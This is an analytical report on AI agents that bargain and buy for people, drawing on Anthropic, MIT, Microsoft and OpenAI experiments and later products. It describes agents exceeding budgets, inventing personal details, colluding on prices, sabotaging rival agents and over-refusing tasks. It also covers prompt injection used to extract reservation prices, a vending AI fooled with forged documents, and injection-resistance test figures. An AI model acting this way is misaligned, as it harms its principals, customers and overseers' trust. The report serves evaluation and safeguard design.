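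The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones, so they did give something up for the group, even if it cost their own side little on average. (In a negotiation tournament at MIT, warm agents did better than cold ones.)

A cooperative agent of this kind serves other people as well as the person it represents. Most participants in an office book swap would probably welcome that, but someone selling a house might object, particularly if the company that built the agent told it to look after everybody, as it did here.

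### What a short conversation leaves out

Project Swap's main finding was that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents did not know enough about the people they represented. In an invented example, Dana would most like a novel, then a biography, then a cookbook, but her agent infers from their chat that she prefers biographies to novels. It trades skilfully and gets the biography. The agent counts this as a complete success, but Dana ends up with her second choice because it misunderstood her preferences.

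An agent that understood Dana's taste perfectly but traded badly might also have missed the novel and ended up with the same biography. The outcome alone does not show whether the agent misread her taste or traded badly. Finding out requires Dana's own ranking, which a company running a commercial service would not normally have.

The 61% match gives a rough idea of how much such misunderstandings can matter. If an agent makes 100 swaps, each time trading a book for one it ranks higher, and the pairs are like the ones in the test, 61 swaps leave the person better off and 39 leave them worse off, for a net gain of 22. An agent that knew the person's ranking would leave them better off in all 100. The real loss is probably smaller, because agents should find it easier to tell a book someone would love from one they would hate than to order two similar thrillers.

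If the score behind Opus's 0.12 advantage comes from Claude's ranking, it measures how well an agent did against Claude's estimate of what its person wanted. A participant whose preferences were estimated wrongly would have received only part of that benefit, or none.

Missing knowledge might matter less where money is involved. In Project Deal, people could state their asking prices and spending limits in the interview, and a number is easier to pass on than a taste in books. But one participant collected his purchases and found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic was impressed that Claude had modelled his preferences so accurately. He had no obvious use for a second snowboard, yet the purchase still counted as a completed deal, so more deals don't necessarily mean better service.

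Agents can also invent details they don't know. One participant's agent offered a free day out with her dog. In the exchange that followed, another employee's agent apologised for a slow reply by describing a move to a new home and an unusual chair. Anthropic calls such details confabulated and suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. Unlike the false spending limit in Liu and colleagues' cologne sale, the story gave the agent no advantage, but the agent still told it in the employee's name. The two people later arranged the outing and took the dog.

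Asking "Do you already own a snowboard?" would have prevented the duplicate purchase. The interviewer could not have known to ask this, because it spoke to people before anyone had listed a snowboard. An agent that could consult its principal during trading could ask once a snowboard was listed.

Answering each question takes time, and saving time is much of why people use agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. According to Realtid, Project Swap's researchers suggest certifying agents and testing whether they have understood their client.

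### Colleagues, small stakes and one family of models

The participants in Project Deal were an unusual group. By August 2026, according to Wilmers and colleagues, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. When Claude ran a small shop at the company in an earlier experiment, employees immediately tried to make it misbehave, so Anthropic described them as "not entirely typical customers". The participants had also volunteered. Their enthusiasm (46% said they would pay for such a service) is therefore a poor guide to what the public would want.

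The survey result is, if anything, more striking because the employees work with Claude every day. They did not clearly prefer the stronger model's results, and there is no reason to expect customers who know less about Claude to be better at telling the difference.

The traders were colleagues who would see each other again, which gave them reasons to go easy on each other, and the company had given everyone the $100 they were spending. It is hard to guess how these conditions affected the gap between Opus and Haiku. Between strangers, a stronger model might gain a larger advantage. With more money at stake, though, people would give their agents clearer limits and check the results more carefully. A 12% loss on a $20 item is easy to overlook, but on a $20,000 car it comes to $2,400, and a buyer can look up what similar cars cost. Nobody knows whether the percentage lost would stay the same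 for larger purchases.

All of the agents were also Claude models. Models from one company may share tendencies that make it easy for them to agree, such as proposing to split the difference. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, a seller's results depended heavily on which company's model was buying. Opus's advantage over Haiku may not hold in a market where the other side uses another company's model. Anthropic also sells both models and benefits if customers believe the more expensive one is worth its price, although it published the data and full statistical results for Project Deal.

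The gap between two general-purpose models may be small compared with the gap that special training can create. Liu and colleagues' buyer gained almost nothing from its negotiations before reinforcement learning, and afterwards it kept most of the surplus, at least against the seller it had trained with. Neither of Anthropic's experiments included an agent trained this way. Its employees' agents, which sometimes announced their own spending limits, would have been easy opponents for one.

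The agents in Project Deal also had little reason to attack each other. Anthropic says it did not make the marketplace especially adversarial, and expects that agents working for companies could face very different incentives, including reasons to trick other agents into revealing private information. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which cites Project Deal as an early step, says the company's researchers "still have a lot of uncertainty" about how agents will interact on a large scale.

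## The MIT tournament and other tests of agents against agents

In February 2025, researchers at MIT held a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The best agents won prizes, so the entrants had more reason to try tough tactics than the colleagues who traded in Anthropic's markets. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Advancing AI Negotiations*.

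The 278 entrants came from more than 40 countries and ranged from students to experienced negotiators. They wrote only the instructions, which a general-purpose language model followed, so no agent learned from its results. In the preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a lease. Each pair of agents met twice in every exercise, once in each role. The final therefore had 38,612 negotiations per exercise (197 × 196), and the whole competition had 180,098.

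The organisers also told every agent to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation, which made the agents follow their designers' instructions more closely. The results are therefore better evidence of how instructions affect bargaining than of how models bargain by default.

Four measures counted towards the ranking. Value claimed is the money or points an agent won for its own side. Value created is the two sides' combined points, which could grow in the two contracts because they had several terms, allowing logrolling. Efficiency is how few turns the agent needed. Subjective value is the counterpart's rating of the experience. Since the counterparts were also AI agents, a model filled in a questionnaire designed for people. In a separate check on 228 ratings by human negotiators, a model's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the people's own (1 would be perfect).

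### Warm agents closed more deals

GPT-4.5 scored each entrant's instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests). Instructions could score high on both. The table shows the estimated change in an agent's result when one score rises from 0 to 100 and the other stays the same. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

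| Exercise | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, completed deals | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | +$12* | −$12* | −$2 | +$1 |
| Used chair | +$6* | −$2 | +$6* | +$8* |
| Employment contract | +223 points* | −66 points* | +52 points | +56 points* |
| Lease | +452 points* | −179 points* | −33 points | +20 points |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. In negotiations over price, the estimated deal rate was about 55% for an agent with no warmth and 73% for one with maximum warmth. When warm agents reached a deal, they usually got worse terms. Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents asked more questions and expressed more gratitude, and that both habits were associated with reaching agreement.

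Vaccaro and colleagues also write that dominant agents tended to cause breakdowns, but their estimates show no significant effect of dominance on the deal rate in any of the four exercises. Dominant agents did have longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended without a deal.

Warmth raised the counterpart's satisfaction with the chair negotiation by about half a point, where the average rating was 4.96. Among completed deals the difference was only 0.02, so the added satisfaction apparently came almost entirely from reaching a deal rather than from the warmth itself.

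Warmth and dominance together explain only about 0.2% of the variation in agents' earnings across individual chair negotiations. Their effect matters more over hundreds of negotiations, where luck averages out. The $6 gain from warmth is then larger than the typical difference between two agents' average earnings.

Entrants chose their own instructions, so warm agents may have differed from cold ones in other ways. One entry, called Loser, consisted of the sentence "Be the worst negotiator possible" and scored 0 for both warmth and dominance. A low warmth score can therefore result from bad instructions as well as harsh ones.

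Another entry, The Art of the Deal, scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth, and told its agent to win by lying and threatening. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value. Therapist 2.0, by contrast, scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. It told its agent to build rapport and then use what it learned to get the most out of the deal, and the agent did well at both. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many entrants had expected toughness to win. After seeing the preliminary results, those who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant on average.

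The overall winner, NegoMate, had to work through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before each negotiation and keep this reasoning hidden. It earned the most points in the two contract exercises and the second-highest satisfaction ratings.

### Prompt injection as a bargaining tactic

An entry called Inject+Voss used prompt injection to obtain private information about what its counterparts would accept. It was among the best agents at claiming value but ranked in about the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which lowered its overall ranking.

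When prompt injection makes an agent reveal its principal's reservation price, the principal bears the loss. The principal might never find out, because the result looks like an ordinary deal at a poor price. Unlike a bluff about one's budget, which the other side can doubt, prompt injection works by making the other agent stop acting for its own side.

The competition tested agents from early 2025, so its results can't show how well current models resist the same tactics. One defence that doesn't depend on the model is to keep the reservation price in a separate program that returns only whether a particular offer is acceptable. The agent then has no exact limit to reveal, although it could still reveal which offers the program has approved.

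### Why ruthless agents did slightly better elsewhere

In Project Swap, the office book exchange, ruthless agents did slightly better than cooperative ones. This does not contradict the MIT result, because the cooperative agents in Project Swap had to look after everyone in the market. Warm agents in the MIT competition had no such duty, and Therapist 2.0 was friendly while pursuing its own interests.

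A breakdown also hurt an agent more in the MIT competition than in Project Swap. An MIT agent that drove away its counterpart had no one else to bargain with in that negotiation, while an agent on Project Swap's trading floor could take its book to someone else. Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, told Walsh that warmth may also matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may keep negotiating however badly the other treats it.

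The tests also scored agents differently. Project Swap counted only the book that an agent's own person received, while the MIT ranking also gave credit for a satisfied counterpart. Among completed deals in the MIT competition, warmth usually reduced what an agent gained, which is closer to what happened in Project Swap. No experiment has yet put the same agents in both settings. One that varied only the number of available partners could show how much of the difference comes from what an agent loses when a negotiation breaks down.

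### Agents that ignored their budgets

A friendly agent that closes many deals doesn't help a user who can't afford them. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents keep to the limits they are given. Nine models bargained over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer knew its budget.

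Each pair negotiated over 50 products at five budgets. For a phone with a retail price of $1,000 and a wholesale cost of $700, the budgets would be $1,200, $1,000, $850, $700 and $560. At $560 there is no bargaining range. The table shows how often six of the models broke their limits.

| Model | Went over budget as buyer | Sold below cost as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
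| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The buyer's agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900.

The agent's own principal bears this loss, and the counterpart gains from it. The stronger models broke their limits less often than the two weakest, but o3, which negotiated the best prices in the study, still went over budget more often than GPT-4o-mini. Training can help. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained almost stopped making offers above its budget. A payment system that rejects any price above the limit would be simpler and more reliable than training.

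Such a system would not stop an agent from paying too much within its budget. Some buyers with $1,200 to spend on a $1,000 product paid more than $1,000. This often happened after the seller asked for the budget and the buyer revealed it, although the buyer's instructions said to do so only if necessary. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid this way, so the more capable models mostly avoided the problem.

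Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers with larger budgets bargained less. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the largest budgets than at the smallest. Part of this gap is automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can't make a permitted purchase without a discount. But in some transcripts, buyers also accepted the seller's price as soon as it fell within their budget.

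Some agents had the opposite problem and kept haggling until the 30-round limit, even after the seller had named its lowest price. This was most common when weaker models had low budgets. The extra rounds waste computing time, which the principal may have to pay for.

Zhu and colleagues estimated how much money weaker agents lose by comparing 39 cases in which all seven of the pairings they examined reached a deal. Weaker buyers paid 1–2% more, and weaker sellers received 7–14% less, than in a negotiation between two copies of DeepSeek-R1. The average purchase cost about $1.4 million because the products included real estate, so the percentages mostly reflect the most expensive items. An extra 2% on the average purchase is nearly $30,000.

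These results also depend on the setting. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, o3 closed fewer deals than average as a seller at every budget, but in Bergemann and colleagues' marketplace it had the highest deal rate of any seller. That marketplace required formal offers and advised its agents to pace their concessions. Zhu and colleagues let the agents talk freely and had GPT-4o judge whether they had agreed, so some apparent budget violations could be the judge's mistakes.

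### Taking the first offer

An agent can also fail its principal by choosing the wrong seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft to study this. In the larger version, 100 agents acted for customers and 300 for businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent could search for businesses, message them, receive proposed orders and pay for one.

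Each customer wanted particular items at a place with particular amenities. In one request, a customer wanted a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The study scored a purchase with:

$$U = V \times F - P$$

*P* is the price, *V* is twice the average price of the items, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. If flautas cost $11 on average, *V* is $22. For a customer who requires live music, buying them for $10 at a restaurant that meets every requirement is worth $12, while buying them for $9 at one without live music is worth −$9. The agent has to ask about the music to know which purchase is better.

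When Bansal and colleagues gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Results were worse when the agents had to search for themselves. Showing them more options did not help. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. (GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so these figures may understate what it can do.)

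Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. They also tended to accept the first proposal they received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the two problems are connected. In their explanation, an agent with a long list contacts more unsuitable businesses, then accepts an offer from one of them because it replies first.

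The customer bears part of this loss, and businesses with better offers but slower replies bear the rest. If most buyers use such agents, businesses have a reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better food. Every model in the study had this bias, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were new at the time. A developer could reduce it without retraining the model, for instance by having a program collect offers for a fixed time and then show them to the agent together in random order.

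Bansal and colleagues also tested whether businesses could manipulate the agents with invented awards, fabricated reviews, false warnings about competitors, and prompt injection. They found weaknesses across models. Successful manipulation harms both the customer and the honest businesses that lose the sale.

In 2026, Microsoft Research reported that agents in its experiments withstood obvious pressure but gave in to whimsical arguments. It also cited a case in which Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded an AI that ran a vending machine to give away snacks and sell at a loss, which the machine's owner bore. They told it, among other things, that they needed a PlayStation "for marketing purposes", and showed it forged official documents.

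### Sellers that stopped competing

All of these failures hurt at least one agent's principal. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test in which the agents served their principals well, probably at the customers' expense. Three to eight agents sold the same product in a Bertrand game, a model of price competition. Each had the same wholesale cost and aimed to maximise its own profit.

In the standard version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller. Suppose the wholesale cost is $10 and every seller charges $15. A seller that drops its price to $14.99 gets all the customers, so the others cut theirs too, and the price falls towards $10. The sellers would earn more if they all stayed at $15.

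When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public price list. Economists call coordination without an agreement tacit collusion.

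Sellers that compete fiercely can end up charging the same price, so equal prices do not prove collusion. The evidence for collusion depends on how far the shared price stays above cost. Anthropic describes the result as collusion but does not report how high the prices were or how many games ended this way.

Copies of a model often make the same choice without consulting each other, which is one reason to take the result seriously. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their working copy of a program the same name, "mvp-game-loop". If every seller's agent reasons that undercutting would start a price war, prices can stay high without the agents communicating. Sellers that use models from different companies may behave less alike.

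The result also complicates the case for training agents to cooperate. Piche and colleagues wanted agents to stop grabbing coins at each other's expense, and that restraint made both players better off. When the players are competing shops, the same restraint raises their profits at the expense of customers, whose interests are not part of either shop's reward.

Newer models did better in some of Anthropic's other tests. In one, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As that source lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85. This ability could help an agent that receives conflicting claims from several sellers.

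In another test, three agents had incompatible orders to rewrite the same program in different programming languages, and none had been told about the others. The agents sabotaged one another's work and sometimes locked each other out, which hurt everyone who needed the program. Mythos 5 agents ended 98% of these conflicts with a truce, while most conflicts between older Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents ended by force or never ended.

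Anthropic reports no such comparison between model generations for the pricing games. Models that better understand each other's aims could be better at keeping prices high, so progress in the other tests is no reason to expect less collusion.

### The same failures in a chat window

A chat assistant can't exceed a user's budget because it can't spend money. It could still advise a user with $500 to pay $900 for a phone, but the user would see the price before paying. The tendency to settle early could also lead to bad advice. If a user says "I can spend up to $1,200", the assistant may call $1,100 a good price because it is within the budget.

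A fast seller loses most of its advantage because the assistant does not receive offers as they arrive. If a user pastes in three offers at once, their order might still affect the recommendation, but the Microsoft experiment did not test that.

Prompt injection remains possible if the user pastes in a seller's message. The assistant might then give advice that favours the seller, or include the highest price the user would pay in a draft reply. The assistant can't send that reply, so the user has a chance to notice and delete the number, which they wouldn't have with an agent that answers sellers directly.

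Price coordination could arise across many conversations, though not within a single one. If hundreds of landlords ask the same assistant what rent to charge, similar answers could bring their rents together even if the landlords never contact each other. Each landlord would see only ordinary advice, and tenants would pay the higher rent. The agents in Anthropic's pricing games set prices themselves, so the games don't show how often advice would have this effect.

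## Assistants that also act, and the limits set on them

During 2025 and 2026, the companies behind the best-known chat assistants began to let them send messages and make payments for users. The companies then had to decide what an assistant may do without asking the user first.

### From Operator to ChatGPT Work

OpenAI launched two products of this kind early in 2025. Operator, released in January, used a web browser much as a person does. It looked at screenshots of the page, moved the cursor, clicked and typed. Deep research, released in February, searched the web for several minutes and wrote a report with sources, but it didn't book or buy anything.

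OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which describes the product's risks and safeguards, briefly explains how it was trained. The model first learned to read a screen and click in the right place from examples, including demonstrations by people. Reinforcement learning then made it better at reasoning, correcting its own errors and handling unexpected events. OpenAI also said it had trained deep research with reinforcement learning on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks. It didn't publish the rewards, so outsiders can't tell whether Operator was rewarded more for finding a lower price or only for completing the purchase. OpenAI has not described training either product to bargain.

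In July 2025 the company combined the two in ChatGPT agent, which could also run code and read a user's files. One sample request in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) was to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent too, and its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, refers users to ChatGPT Work, which launched in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), ChatGPT Work can work on a project for hours and act across the user's apps and files.

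OpenAI then introduced personal agents called dots in September 2026. They run continuously in the background and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents* (2026). OpenAI describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything", as quoted in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. On its help page for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had advised users to avoid vague requests such as "Check my email and handle everything."

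### Confirmations, supervision and refusals

Before adding safeguards to Operator, OpenAI gave it 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. Operator made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Users could have undone eight of them within a few minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person, the wrong item in a food order and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

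OpenAI's main remedy was to have Operator show the user what it is about to do and ask for approval before it completes a purchase or sends an email. In a test with 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI says that these confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Since the two figures are almost the same, the estimate seems to assume that users catch nearly every mistake they are shown. If they caught only half, the reduction would be about 46%.

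Operator also had a supervised "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email, which paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page. It refused some high-risk tasks altogether, including bank transfers and stock trades, and in a test of such tasks it refused 94% of the time. This caution also led to more unnecessary refusals. On OpenAI's standard test for excessive refusals, Operator passed 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on.

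A few months later, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o version of Operator with one based on o3, which it had also trained on examples of when to confirm and when to refuse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares both versions with ChatGPT agent. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each behaved correctly.

| Test | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
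| Asks before an action that needs confirmation | 90.8 | 92.1 | 91.0 |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92 | 98 | 89 |
| Ignores irrelevant instructions on a web page | 82 | 89 | 95 |
| Resists attempts to extract data already in the conversation | 75 | 80 | 78 |
| Resists attempts to make it fetch private data and send it out | 58 | 75 | 67 |

ChatGPT agent did worse than the o3 version of Operator in four of the five rows, although it had more tools. The difference in the first row is small, and OpenAI says the test underestimates how often ChatGPT agent asks. The last three rows cover prompt injection tests of the model alone, without OpenAI's monitors and filters. The model failed 33% of the time in the last row, so a product that can read email needed those extra protections.

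The results for the most serious actions were much better. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. It also passed all eight manual tests of whether it would share sensitive data by mistake.

### Muse on the telephone

Meta released its own personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist describes how Muse found a similar but cheaper plan from their current internet provider. Muse then offered to phone the provider, ask for the customer retention team, and seek a lower bill. If the call failed, the columnist could still switch to the cheaper plan, which gave them a good alternative in bargaining terms.

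Meta made Muse's phone calls available to all paying users in the United States in November. Tom's Guide's *Meta’s Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you* explains that Muse finds the number, decides which details to pass on, works through the recorded menus and waits on hold. Subscriptions start at $20 a month. Many businesses hang up on Muse, partly because they take it for spam.

Reuters found from internal posts that human contractors placed some of Muse's calls during a test in September. According to The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Meta employee who had asked Muse to negotiate an internet and cable bill found from the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference. A Meta vice-president wrote that people could raise the success rate of calls to between 95% and 98%, above what the AI achieved, and that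 the company had paused the test.

People who answer a call from Muse may not know that the caller is an AI. In a call shared by a Meta employee, Muse said that it was calling on his behalf and transcribing the conversation, but did not explicitly say that it was an AI, according to Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026). This matters for Strudler's argument about bluffing, which requires a negotiator to knowingly accept the risk of false claims. None of these reports gives figures on how much money Muse saves people by bargaining.

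### Why "hybrid" is the better word

These products have added actions without replacing chat. OpenAI's desktop app has separate modes for everyday questions (Chat), longer tasks (Work) and programming (Codex), according to Business Standard's *How ChatGPT Work agent lays foundation for OpenAI's AI super app ambition*. Andrew Ambrosino, who leads the app's development, said in Big Technology's *OpenAI's Plans For Its New ChatGPT Superapp* that the user chooses between Work and Codex because OpenAI often "can't necessarily tell what you want". While ChatGPT Work carries out a task, the user can answer its questions, redirect it and approve important actions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.

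The best evidence on how people and agents divide the work comes from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A Claude model read each session and listed the decisions in it. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction from a person led to about ten actions by Claude.

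People who knew the subject well delegated more. Each expert instruction set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Anthropic could verify success in 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28–33% of sessions with people who had at least intermediate knowledge. An AI model produced all the ratings by reading the transcripts. The study leaves out sessions that run without a person, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of use, so people probably make a smaller share of decisions overall than these figures suggest.

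A similar division between planning and execution would be riskier in bargaining. A programmer can test whether the agent's choices worked, and usually doesn't care which of two sound methods it used. In the bicycle sale, the buyer's planning decision is to buy a bicycle for at most $100. How quickly to raise the offer is an execution decision, but it determines whether the buyer pays $65 or $95, and no test can show afterwards whether the seller would have accepted less.

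### How often to ask

Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, quotes Operator's instructions, which were to confirm with the user only the final step of any task that affects the outside world, including purchases and messages. Operator was not to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart, so in an ordinary shop the user answers one question per purchase.

In a negotiation, however, every message affects the outside world. An offer can bind the buyer as soon as the seller accepts it, and a careless remark can reveal the buyer's maximum price. Under Operator's rule, a buyer who haggles for eight rounds would have to approve eight messages, which would save little work over writing them. If the agent asks for approval only before payment, it may already have agreed to the price.

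Users can avoid this by approving a range in advance. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for the bicycle but tells the agent to ask before agreeing to more than $85. The agent can then buy it for $80 without interrupting the buyer, and asks only once if the seller insists on $90. It also can't reveal the $100 limit, because the buyer never gave it that number. But someone else may buy the bicycle for $90 while the agent waits for an answer.

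Such a limit can also make the agent a stronger bargainer. Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain from negotiating through an agent whose instructions are hard to change. This agent could truthfully say "I can't go above $85 without asking". The buyer trained by Liu and colleagues falsely claimed a similar limit of $30.

Answering an agent's frequent questions also takes time and attention. Early users of Operator complained that it was slow and needed supervision, although one wrote in a Reddit post that Futurism quoted that it "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to". At Anthropic, where agents write more than employees have time to read, Wilmers and colleagues found that employees now spend time building tools to monitor the agents.

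In an illustrative example from its own use of Codex, OpenAI reports that 720 of 10,000 actions needed permission, and that an automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and passed three on to the user. At ten seconds each, a user would need two hours to answer all 720 requests, but half a minute to answer three. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests in a row is also unlikely to read the next one carefully.

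Automatic review catches some risks better than others. A program can recognise an attempt to delete files or contact an unknown website, but a $95 purchase that the agent could have made for $70 looks normal. The reviewer may also approve requests it should have blocked, and the example doesn't show how many of the 713 were mistakes.

Users of dots can decide which actions a dot may perform alone, which need approval and which are blocked. When a dot has no assigned task, it can do research but can't send messages or change anything without permission. The right settings depend on how easily the user can undo an action. Most of Operator's 13 mistakes were easy to reverse, so asking the user to approve every such action would have taken more attention than it saved. But an email sent to the wrong person can go unnoticed until someone looks at the address.

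ChatGPT agent could in some cases continue without the feedback it had requested, according to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted by MIT. This saves time when the agent is asking about the layout of a slide, but when it is asking whether to accept a price, it should treat silence as a refusal.

A trained habit of asking can also weaken from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, one of its safety executives said, it "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, played down the delay, saying the model was a little worse on a few tests.

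### Mandates that a seller can check

A mandate records what an agent may agree to or spend. If it is only in the agent's written instructions, the model can misread it, and the seller cannot check it. Several companies therefore want people to sign mandates digitally, so that anyone who receives one can verify who issued it and that nobody has altered it.

Google introduced a system of this kind, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. If the user is present, they sign the exact contents and price of the shopping cart. If they want the agent to buy something later, they sign conditions in advance, such as two concert tickets for no more than $200 in total, and the agent may pay once it finds an offer that meets them. If there is a dispute, the shop and the payment company can use the signed records as evidence of what the user authorised.

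*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, recommends three checks whenever an agent makes an important request. The business should first verify who operates the agent, then check that the customer's permission covers the action and is still valid. Finally, it should apply its own limits, such as capping spending or asking the customer again before anything irreversible. Loosemore includes the last check because a hijacked agent won't stay within its permission, and because an agent working inside a customer's browser may be impossible to tell apart from the customer.

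ChatGPT agent signed every request it sent to a website. The site could use the signature to confirm that the request came from OpenAI's product, but not to find out what the user had allowed the agent to buy.

Signed permissions work best when the seller has a fixed price. Loosemore's permission states what the agent may do, how much it may spend and until when. In a negotiation, a seller who can read "up to $100" knows the most the buyer will pay and has little reason to accept $75. A signed permission for bargaining would have to prove that an offer is within the limit without revealing the limit.

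### Keeping the price away from the model

In another approach, the language model does not set the binding price. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration by Babak Hodjat, the technology company's chief AI officer. AI agents look for products and talk to each other, but the prices they mention are not binding. An ordinary program, the arbiter, receives a private spending ceiling from the buyer's side and a sealed minimum price from the seller's software, neither of them chosen by a language model.

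With *B* for the buyer's ceiling, *S* for the seller's minimum and *L* for the list price, the program calculates:

$$U = \min(B, L), \qquad P = \frac{U+S}{2} \quad \text{if } S \le U$$

If *S* is higher than *U*, there is no agreement. Otherwise, *P* is the Nash bargaining solution.

In Cognizant's example, a travel package has a list price of $1,050. The buyer will pay up to $1,000 and the seller will accept as little as $910. The price is set at the midpoint of those limits, $955, which leaves each side $45 better off than its limit. The buyer must approve the offer before the program reserves the money, checks that the package is available and issues a receipt. If the buyer would pay at most $900, the program would report that no agreement was possible.

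The arbiter prevents several of the failures that researchers found in AI negotiators. An agent can't exceed its budget, sell below cost or give in to a sad story. A rich buyer also can't pay more than the list price, because *U* is never higher than it. If the list price were $940, the same two people would trade at $925.

But both sides can still gain by misstating their limits. If the buyer enters $920 instead of $1,000, the price falls to $915 and the buyer saves another $40. If they enter $900, they lose a deal that would have been worth $45 to them. Cognizant acknowledges this weakness, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies that no arbiter can remove it entirely.

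The final price can also reveal information about private limits, as Cognizant mentions. A buyer who knows the formula can double $955, subtract their own $1,000 and get $910, the seller's minimum. The seller can work out the buyer's ceiling in the same way. If the same customer returned next year with the same $1,000 limit, the seller could claim a minimum of $999 and charge $999.50. A program that added some randomness to the price would make this harder, but it would also be less predictable.

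The formula considers only price, so it can't trade a higher price for free cancellation or an earlier delivery. Both sides also have to trust whoever runs the arbiter. Cognizant expects that independent companies would have to run it, and warns that an arbiter could become a bottleneck.

### Lawyers, brokers and negotiating norms

Programs can enforce a spending limit, but they can't easily determine how loyal an agent should be to its principal when that loyalty harms someone else. In October 2026, the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* reported that Anthropic had consulted law firms about this. Two people familiar with the company's thinking said it wanted to understand how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a fair outcome. Anthropic declined to comment.

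According to NDTV Profit's summary of the report, Anthropic is examining what it calls "negotiating norms", including how often an agent should consult its user and how it should judge the reliability of other AI systems without becoming increasingly suspicious. The company has also considered a digitally signed document that states the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow. Realtid, a Swedish business site, compares this document to a power of attorney.

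Lawyers are a useful model for loyalty and confidentiality, but the comparison fails when one company supplies both agents. American lawyers generally can't represent opposing sides in a negotiation unless both clients give informed consent, and in some cases not even then. A company with millions of users will often have its model on both sides of a sale. If it tells every agent to seek a fair outcome, it partly decides how much each customer gets. Telling them all to be ruthless may cause more negotiations to end without a deal, as happened in the MIT competition.

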